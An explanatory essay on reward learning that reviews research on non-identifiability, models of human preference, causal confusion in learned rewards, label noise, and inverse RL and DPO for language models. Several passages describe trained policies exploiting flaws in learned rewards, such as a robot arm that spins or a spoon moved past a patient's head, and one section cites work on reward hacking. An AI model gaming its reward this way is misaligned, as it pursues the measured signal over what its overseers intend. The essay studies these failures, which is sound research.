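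When many explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation is close to that minimum because it adds only a line or two of code to the policy. The flower-hating gardener is the sensible explanation with a minus sign added to both the reward and the planner, so the two are almost equally simple, and simplicity gives little basis for choosing between them.

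They prove these two points for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the minimum. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate (for instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from mistakes.

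Critics of the conjecture reply that the sensible explanation may be complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour may be that people want things and pursue them imperfectly. They add that the same argument would apply to physics, where a law that simply lists every event in the universe would "explain" them all, yet few people conclude that physicists can't rely on simplicity. A defender can answer that physicists mostly want predictions, on which the rival explanations agree, whereas a robot has to separate the gardener's goals from the gardener's mistakes to determine which behaviour to serve and which to correct.

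The critics seem right that the conjecture is unproven, but even if it is false, simplicity doesn't exclude the flower-hating gardener. Excluding the gardener requires an extra assumption, for example that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think that people understand each other because they share many of them. Reward learning is therefore still possible under their result, but somebody has to supply part of the behavioural model, and nobody can tell from the data whether that part is right.

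### Demonstrators who are still learning

Standard models also assume that the demonstrator's skill stays the same. Suppose the gardener crosses the flowerbed on the first 30 runs, then discovers the path and crosses on only 11.4% of later runs. After 100 runs in total, an algorithm that treats all runs alike estimates the advantage of crossing at about −1 instead of −4.1. After 1,000 runs the estimate is −3.6, because the first 30 are a smaller share of the data.

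In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask when the effect of early mistakes fades like this. Their observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards. They consider two kinds of learner.

A "no-regret" learner is one whose average loss per step shrinks to zero. The observer can do almost as well by simply assuming that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one. In a task with a single state, the observer's total loss is then at most one unit more than the learner's. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks, since a learner can settle on the best action without showing how the others compare.

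The other kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational, and its estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. It keeps making mistakes even after it has learned the rewards, and the frequencies of those mistakes reveal the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who uses these frequencies recovers the rewards over time, given the learner's $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards over all actions. They also expect the observer to match this learner's policy at a certain rate, but this is still a conjecture. An algorithm can therefore learn much less from a gardener who stops making mistakes after learning than from one who continues to make them.

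### Do people judge clips by their summed reward?

Preference-based methods usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second clip includes a penalty, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

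Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They define the regret of a clip $\sigma$ as the value that its actions lose compared with the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V_\star(s_t) - Q_\star(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The probability of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward.

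In the garden, waiting at the gate for one step and setting out on the path both earn a reward of 0, so the summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. But waiting delays the robot's arrival at the dock, which lowers the value by 0.81. The regret model therefore gives a 69% chance of preferring the clip in which the robot sets out.

"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that unlimited answers from a labeller who follows the regret model are always enough to identify the optimal policies. It also describes three cases in which unlimited answers based on summed reward are not enough.

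The first labeller makes no mistakes, so their answers show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble earns 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better. A labeller who compares only the total reward in each clip gives the same answers in both cases. A labeller who judges by regret prefers any clip of the gamble, even a losing one, when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9.

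The summed-reward model also fails in tasks that can end at different times, even if the labeller makes mistakes, because comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the robot avoids the goal forever. Knox and colleagues saw this failure in grid tasks, where the summed-reward model did catastrophically badly until they added a workaround.

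In the last case, each clip is a single step, so the discount factor has no effect on its total reward. When the flowerbed penalty is 2, the best route goes around the flowerbed at a discount factor of 0.9 and across it at 0.5, but a labeller who compares single steps by their rewards gives the same answers at both discount factors.

These proofs show which rule would be more useful for people to follow, not which one they do follow. To find out, the team taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the reward by a point or two per step. The team explained the rewards as sums of money and removed people who had not understood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss:

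| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means the model gave the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, and a loss of 0.62 means it gave 54%. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts people well, partly because the data include ties, on which neither can do better than chance. A second test supports the idea behind the regret model more directly. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle in a better position relative to where it started.

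The choice of model mattered less for the policies. When the team learned from about 18 to 91 answers at a time, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The answers included a second batch of comparisons that the team had collected specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policies were worse than acting at random.

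The regret model also has weaknesses. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in a task they don't know well. It also assumes that they prefer a sound decision with a bad outcome to a poor decision that succeeds by luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that the instructions and the interface influence which they use.

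### What the reward model cannot see

A labeller may also know things that are not in the learned reward's input. Suppose the robot's camera shows bare soil whether or not the gardener has sown seeds there. The labeller remembers where the seeds were sown and objects when the robot drives over them, but not when it drives over empty soil. A reward that depends only on the current image must score both cases the same, however many answers the labeller gives.

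*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the usual remedy for partial observability, which is to let the reward depend on a belief. A belief is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. This adds a new model that can be wrong. If the soil has an 80% chance of containing seeds and crushing them has a reward of −5, driving over the soil has an expected reward of −4. A robot that wrongly puts the chance at 50% can explain the labeller's answers only by inferring that crushing seeds has a reward of −8.

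Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as that number grows. The second comes from errors in the robot's model of the world, which more comparisons don't remove. The third is a bias from the method that keeps the calculation stable. The bound assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that errors in the belief fade instead of building up. To ensure that these errors fade, Zolnouri and Cayci require different states to lead to similar next states much of the time. If the observations identify the states almost perfectly, the probabilities of the next states must overlap by more than three quarters for any two states. The garden doesn't meet this condition, because the gate and the path lead to different places. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so beliefs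 may still be accurate there.

### Are preferences less exposed?

If people judge clips by summed reward, learning from comparisons avoids some of the assumptions that learning from demonstrations requires. The algorithm doesn't need a model of how the labeller thinks the world works or, if it sums rewards without discounting, of how the labeller discounts the future. After watching both runs in full, an impatient gardener who steered the robot across the flowerbed might still say that going round was better. Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong discount factors and dynamics concern policies, so they don't apply directly to comparisons.

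The regret model removes much of this advantage. A clip's regret depends on what could happen next and how much the future counts, so the labeller's discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics matter again. The reward also affects regret only through the advantages of actions, which S'-redistribution leaves unchanged. Noisy comparisons would then be as ambiguous as noisy demonstrations and would no longer determine the reward of every possible transition.

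If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the reward that best fits their answers is each action's advantage, plus a constant. A perfect fit in adversarial IRL also gives each action its advantage, so the reward learned here can fail in the same way when the garden is mirrored.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to preferences, since a labeller who wants the opposite and always picks the clip they like less gives the same answers as a sensible one. The case for preferences is therefore that their model of human behaviour may have fewer parts to get wrong. This depends on an assumption about how people judge clips, and the delivery experiment is evidence against it. That experiment also suggests that the wrong model need not do much harm once there are a few hundred answers, but it covered only one small game whose rewards people had been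 taught. The participants also drove the vehicle themselves while they learned the game. A similar experiment could record those drives as demonstrations from the same people under the same known reward, and directly compare how much worse each method does when its model of them is wrong.

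## When does preference-based learning recover the wrong reward?

Preference-based learning can recover the wrong reward even from tens of thousands of correct preference labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

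For each task the team took an expert policy and replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones, to get a wide range of good and bad runs. They recorded 324 runs and paired each with every other, which makes 52,326 comparisons. A synthetic labeller always picked the run with the higher true return. The team then froze the learned reward, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward:

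| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

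The last two rows show that the first policy scored higher than the second under the learned reward in all three tasks. The learned reward therefore favours the wrong behaviour, and policy training did not cause the error.

More comparisons helped in only some tasks. In Feeding, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success stayed near zero, and in Reacher the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. All 52,326 comparisons follow from a single ranking of 324 runs, so together they contain at most about 2,240 bits of information, as much as 2,240 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could provide.

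HalfCheetah, the running task, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network receives as an input. The reward learned from all 52,326 comparisons ranked the good policy above the bad one, and the remaining failure was in policy training.

### How does a coincidence become a goal?

Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a learned reward depends on something that accompanies success in the comparisons but doesn't cause it. In the Feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approach the mouth from the front. A correct reward would penalise the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Both rewards are higher when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth than when it is 20 cm in front. When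 the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is lower than at the mouth but the learned reward is higher, so the robot moves the spoon past the patient's head.

In Reacher, fast rotation of the joints happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, and the network gave it a small positive weight. If the weight were 0.01 and the recorded speeds never exceeded 10, rotation would add at most 0.1 per step, which would seldom change which of two runs had the higher total. A policy that spun the arm at a speed of 1,000 would collect 10 per step. Testing on new pairs cannot reveal this error if they come from the same kinds of runs. Reinforcement learning exposed it by searching beyond those runs for the highest learned reward, which produced an arm that folded up and spun.

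Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward needs. Removing relevant inputs did harm. When the reward network in Feeding had no information about the food, the robot spilled it and brought the spoon to the mouth anyway, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward network needed the missing information.

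On the Itch Scratching task, nothing the team tried worked, including more data and larger networks, until they added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. A scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. The team suspects that networks instead learn simpler patterns that hold throughout a run.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the problem in a more controlled setting, where a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red during training. The learned reward ranked 98% of new preference pairs correctly, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. Guessing would give 50%, so the image-based reward was mostly following colour. But in a task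 where the arm pushed the cube, a reward learned from numerical inputs still ranked 99% of pairs correctly after the swap.

If size and colour always coincide, more comparisons of the same kind can't show which one the labeller is judging by. Hwang and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks together, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other. Even then, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved the standard method. With 1,000 comparisons per task, adding the labeller's reason, "the cube is larger", raised accuracy on the swapped cubes from 60% to 82%. This suggests that the labeller's answers alone lacked information the network needed.

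### Can the reward train a second policy?

Tien and colleagues mostly learned rewards from a fixed set of runs. Researchers more commonly alternate between improving the policy and collecting preferences about its latest behaviour, and they often judge the learned reward by that policy alone. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tested whether the final reward could also be used to train a new policy from scratch.

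In HalfCheetah, the researchers kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 but varied how long the policy trained during reward learning, up to eight million steps. With more training, the original policy performed better, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed worse. This is probably because a policy that trains longer soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running and few show the stages between bad and good. A new policy starts by moving at random, and the reward was learned from little data on that kind of movement.

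This helps explain why the preference-based reward in PointMaze still worked after retraining. Its clips came from a fixed, broad distribution rather than an improving policy, so the PointMaze result is weak evidence about rewards learned in the usual way.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy stayed inside, so the clips contained little evidence about the outer room, and the network sometimes gave a cell there a higher reward than any cell inside. Some new policies beat the original, but almost as many earned nearly nothing. With the average of five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Separately trained networks tend to make their errors in different places, so averaging lowers the mistakenly high rewards. The original policies did about equally well with one network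 or five, so evaluating only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

This failure does not always occur. In a smaller grid, more policy training had no clear effect on new policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward eventually grew. The researchers also caution that their tasks were simple and that what helps in them may not help at a larger scale.

More recent evidence is encouraging, but it concerns rewards written by a person and then adjusted with corrections learned from comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), new policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to optimal in simulations of traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic restrictions. In the insulin task, however, the results deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had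 during reward learning, evidently because some errors remained and took longer to exploit. The team didn't run this test on rewards learned from comparisons alone.

### Which errors can a comparison expose?

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two clips' total rewards, so any reward the clips have in common cancels out. If every pair in the garden shows one robot going round the flowerbed and another waiting at the gate, the answers contain no information about the penalty for entering the flowerbed. The learned penalty then depends on how the network generalises, no matter how many such pairs the gardener judges.

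Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed small grid tasks around this problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and end there, calm water coincides with success. If the reward network learns to reward calm water, an agent trained on that reward will learn to stop anywhere. Only runs that stop away from the goal can expose this mistake.

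With standard preference learning, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In a grid with lava, the average return over five repetitions was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some repetitions learned the right goal and others learned the coincidence. The team's own method, which picks the most informative runs and sorts them into a full ranking, averaged 17.7 with the same number of questions, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Picking individual pairs for their expected information was less reliable, averaging 13.3 with lava but only 7.3 in an empty grid, where the standard method reached 12.9. The team describes its statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly in a task about finding the right door.

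Another option is to ask for preferences about the policy's new behaviour as it appears. In the Feeding task, one correct answer about a spoon behind the patient's head would contradict the learned reward. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test with 50 rounds, each adding ten runs from the latest policy and all the resulting comparisons. The policies still did badly even though the learned reward's accuracy on test pairs stayed high, so narrow initial data can't be the whole explanation.

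Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success by comparing the current policy's runs with those of a separate reference policy. When half the comparisons instead paired two runs from the current policy, learning was less stable and needed more answers, although this eventually helped on the pandemic task. An untrained reference policy worked about as well as a good one, probably because it visited different states.

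### What do wrong answers do?

People also make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can distort the learned reward. For clips with rewards of 10 and 5, a wrong answer has 148 times as much influence on the fit as a correct one. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) points out that this ratio grows with the difference in reward.

Random mistakes can still leave the clips in the right order if there are enough answers. Suppose a labeller always knows which clip is better but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With enough answers about similar pairs, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. It falls to 1.4 at a 20% error rate and 0.4 at 40%. The order is right in each case, but the sizes are wrong because a slightly better clip gets the same advantage as a far better one. With few answers, chance can also reverse the order.

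Rajaram and colleagues tested this on six simulated robotics data sets, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They flipped some of the labels at random, then trained policies on fixed recordings. The first two rows below are averages over the six data sets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. SARA, their own method, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred runs as a group, so each label matters less. The last two rows are for the Bradley-Terry network on one data set, which contains many expert runs of a walking robot.

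| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Bradley-Terry network | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Return, SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Walking robot: return | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | 93.7 |
| Walking robot: correlation with true reward | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.14 |

Flipping 10% of the labels did no harm on average. With 20% flipped, the walking robot's return still hardly changed, even though the learned reward had almost no correlation with the true one. Training on fixed recordings probably hid the reward's errors, because it gives a policy little opportunity to find strange behaviour that the reward overvalues.

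Policies that can explore are less protected. Tien and colleagues used a labeller that followed the Bradley-Terry model and mislabelled under 3% of the pairs, most of which were close calls. Policies became much worse, even though accuracy on test pairs stayed high. For the Feeding task, the team measured the EPIC distance from each learned reward to the true one. On the recorded runs, the reward learned from these labels was closer than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the runs of the trained policies, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

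Larger data sets may tolerate more noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its predicted scaling trend persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser. It suggests this is because averaging out noise takes more samples. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, found a case in which adding noisy comparisons made the policy worse, even though the share of errors stayed the same.

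Averaging also requires the errors to be unrelated to what the clips show. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed which answers were wrong while keeping the number of errors the same. They used a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels. These are the average returns in HalfCheetah:

| Wrong answers fall on | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
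|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar runs | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the network is least sure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

In the last row, every answer about the most uncertain pairs is wrong, so no correct answers about them can outweigh the errors. The results varied a lot between repetitions, and the pattern was weaker for a walking robot. Errors about similar runs can be fairly harmless. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model gave wrong answers 46% of the time, mostly about nearly identical images. The policy trained on its answers had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was distributed at random. Confusing two almost equally good clips does little harm, but a pair that the network is unsure about may differ greatly in true reward.

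Rajaram and colleagues cite realistic error rates of 5% to 38%, but some human data look worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels for two data sets of a robotic hand turning a pen contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time. We would not expect random mistakes alone to push the rate above 50%, so the labelers may have been judging something other than total reward, as the regret model of preferences would suggest.

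### Which failures do demonstrations share?

Narrow coverage and optimisation pressure affect learning from both demonstrations and preferences. Adversarial IRL and preference-based learning can each produce a reward that works for the policy trained alongside it but fails for a new one, because both may learn mostly from the first policy's behaviour.

Robots that learn from demonstrations can also learn to rely on coincidences. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that should look for a cup but may learn to locate it from a nearby bowl, which fails if someone moves the bowl. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot learned two ways to pull books from a shelf. Each way appeared more often with one background colour in the demonstrations, and the colour then influenced which way the robot chose. These robots copied actions rather than inferring rewards, but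 an IRL network with the same inputs could make the same mistake.

Comparisons also provide little information, at most one bit per answer. In a related task, *RENEW* (2026) trained networks to predict how small simulated environments change from step to step, and needed about a million comparisons between predictions to match the results of training on 1,000 recorded transitions. A demonstration provides more information because it ranks the chosen route against every alternative at once, including those nobody has recorded.

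Older IRL algorithms find the best behaviour for each candidate reward and compare it with the expert's. Under the faulty reward from Feeding, the best behaviour would take the spoon behind the patient's head, which the expert would not do, so the algorithm would adjust the reward. Fitting a reward to a fixed set of comparisons doesn't include this check, so the error stays until a labeller sees a clip that exposes it. A researcher can show a labeller such a clip without anyone demonstrating the task.

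## Do the findings hold for language models?

In theory, demonstrations and preferences can provide exactly the same information about the reward for a language model. Developers normally use both. They first train the model to imitate good written answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward to these comparisons and use it to train the model. This second step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies Christiano and colleagues' method to text. Some researchers also infer a reward from the written answers. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) used IRL to fine-tune language models and suggested that combining it more closely with preference data could make rewards more robust.

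### A whole answer as one action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat writing as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore known and never random, and only the reward is missing.

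A simpler version treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole answer $y$ as a single action. A demonstration is a written answer, and a preference is a judgement between two answers to the same prompt. Each action has only one outcome, so S'-redistribution can't occur. Adding a token always works the same way, so nothing corresponds to the moved wall in PointMaze. Potential shaping can still occur, but only by subtracting the same number from the reward of every answer to a given prompt. The dynamics become uncertain again if the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because the next state then depends on what the user or tool returns.

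### What does each source reveal?

RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

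$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy resembles a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that it starts from the reference model's habits instead of treating all answers alike. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

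The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so $\lambda$ and both models' probabilities determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

For example, suppose a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, a prompt from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Only three answers are possible, and $\lambda$ is 4:

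| Advice | True reward | Reference model | Tuned policy | $\lambda$ × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise and offer a new date | 2 | 20% | 27.1% | 1.22 |
| Apologise briefly | 1 | 30% | 31.7% | 0.22 |
| Say you were busy | 0 | 50% | 41.2% | −0.78 |

The last column is the true reward minus 0.78, so the gaps between the answers are correct. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model reveals the same gaps, for instance by preferring the first answer to the second 73.1% of the time. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change the tuned policy or the labeller's choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove both points in general. The missing constant is harmless as long as the reward is used only to choose between answers to the same prompt.

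In this idealised case, neither source has an advantage in identifiability. If rewards learned from the two sources still differ in quality, the cause must be coverage, the amount of data, misspecification or the learning algorithm.

### Which assumptions do human answers break?

The derivation for demonstrations needs three things that a tuned language model can provide and a human author can't:

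| Assumption | Answers from a tuned model | Answers written by people |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model is known | Yes, if the developers kept it | No such model exists |
| The author maximises one reward minus the penalty | Roughly, if training went well | Doubtful |
| Researchers can compute the probability of any answer | Yes, with access to the model | No, they often have one answer per prompt |

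Without a reference model, researchers can't separate what authors value from what people tend to write. In the example, the tuned policy gives the worst advice most often because the reference model did. Using the logarithm of the policy's probability as the reward, without dividing by the reference probability, would rank the three answers in reverse.

Some methods do use that logarithm. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which can take essentially this form. The proof assumes the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that people write with many different goals and levels of skill. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model that imitates them will repeat it about half the time, even though nobody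 wants it to. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses a bias towards trivial text that arises when the reward is a fine-tuned model's log-probability. It corrects the bias by comparing the fine-tuned model with a more general one, much as the log ratio does.

The number of possible answers causes another problem. The formula for the policy assumes a known list of all of them, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial, but a person writing a reply considers only a few. One written answer also gives almost no information about the probabilities of the others, so a reward network has to generalise from other prompts.

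A comparison needs neither a menu nor a reference model, but pooling several people's comparisons can produce data that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. In an example from the same tutorial, three raters rank three answers from best to worst as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Two of the three raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score, although each rater has a clear favourite.

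Comparisons can also have poor coverage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived, doesn't learn a separate reward. It puts the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the language model until the ratio fits the comparisons. In one example from the tutorial, the reference model gives two answers with equal probability and never gives a third, and the only comparison favours the first answer over the second. DPO can then move almost all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, without increasing its loss. Training on a separate reward with the penalty prevents this, because the policy can't give an answer that the reference model never gives.

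### Recovering a known reward from a trained model

The derivation fits best when the demonstrator is a language model trained on a known reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, set this up with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model using a toxic-text classifier as the true reward, then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs.

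The IRL method paired outputs from the tuned model with outputs from the original one and looked for a reward that scored the tuned outputs higher, so its data are effectively comparisons. This contrast is sensible in theory, because a perfect classifier for telling the two models' outputs apart would learn the log ratio of the probabilities the models assign to an output.

On 500 labelled test sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Both were slightly more accurate than the true reward. A perfect copy of the true reward would have scored lower, so accuracy on these labels can't measure how close a recovered reward is to the true one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

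Joselowitz and colleagues also trained models on the recovered rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

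For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the true one, within the margin of error. The result for the larger model is weak evidence, because even the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

The team saved 60 versions of the reward during training and found that versions with similar accuracy could assign quite different scores. They attribute this to non-identifiability. Some of these differences may be only in scale or an added constant, which wouldn't change the ranking of the answers.

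Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, repeated the exercise with four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs for each. Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They also measured a simplified STARC distance from the true reward, which runs from 0 for equivalent scores to 2 for opposite ones. These are the results of the maximum-entropy versions for the largest model, where F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1:

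| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using true labels to find errors | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using only the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In the paper's table, the version that classified best was furthest from the true reward, although the text describes it as the closest. The maximum-margin versions show the same pattern. Part of the distance may be harmless, because the calculation subtracts one average from all the scores instead of a separate average for each prompt. When the team trained a model on the recovered rewards, its toxicity rate fell to about 6% with failure-aware IRL and 9% with standard IRL, compared with 4% with the true reward.

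These experiments show that a reward can be recovered well enough to be useful when the demonstrator is a tuned model and its untuned version is available. Toxicity is also a much simpler target than the overall quality of an answer.

### Reward models trained on demonstrations

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learned a reward for general conversation from demonstrations alone. They started with a model of seven billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of AI-written dialogues. They fitted a reward that scored UltraChat's answers above the model's own, trained the model on that reward, and repeated both steps. The 2026 tutorial trained a reward from the same starting model on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences that GPT-4 supplied. Both tested their rewards on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward gives the better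 of two answers the higher score:

| Type of question | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 79.6% | 95.1% |
| Difficult chat | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| Safety | 48.9% | 63.7% |
| Reasoning | 87.9% | 69.2% |
| Average | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The averages are close, unlike the results in PointMaze. But the demonstration-trained reward did far better than the preference-trained one on reasoning, and slightly worse than guessing on safety. If UltraChat contains few refusals, a reward for resembling its answers could penalise a model for refusing a dangerous request. The two data sets also differ in prompts and size, so the table can't show that the kind of data caused any of these differences.

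The algorithm affected the average more than the data did. The tutorial also tested the log ratio from a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In theory, this log ratio is as good a reward as a separately trained one, but it averaged only 51.2%. A reward trained on both UltraChat and UltraFeedback did best, at 72.6%.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward for summarising text from 10,000 demonstrations by a larger model trained on human preferences with RLHF. The learned reward agreed more with human comparisons after each round, although it was not trained on any. But the larger model's summaries already reflected human preferences because of its training, and summaries written by people might not convey those preferences as clearly.

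### Can a policy exploit these rewards?

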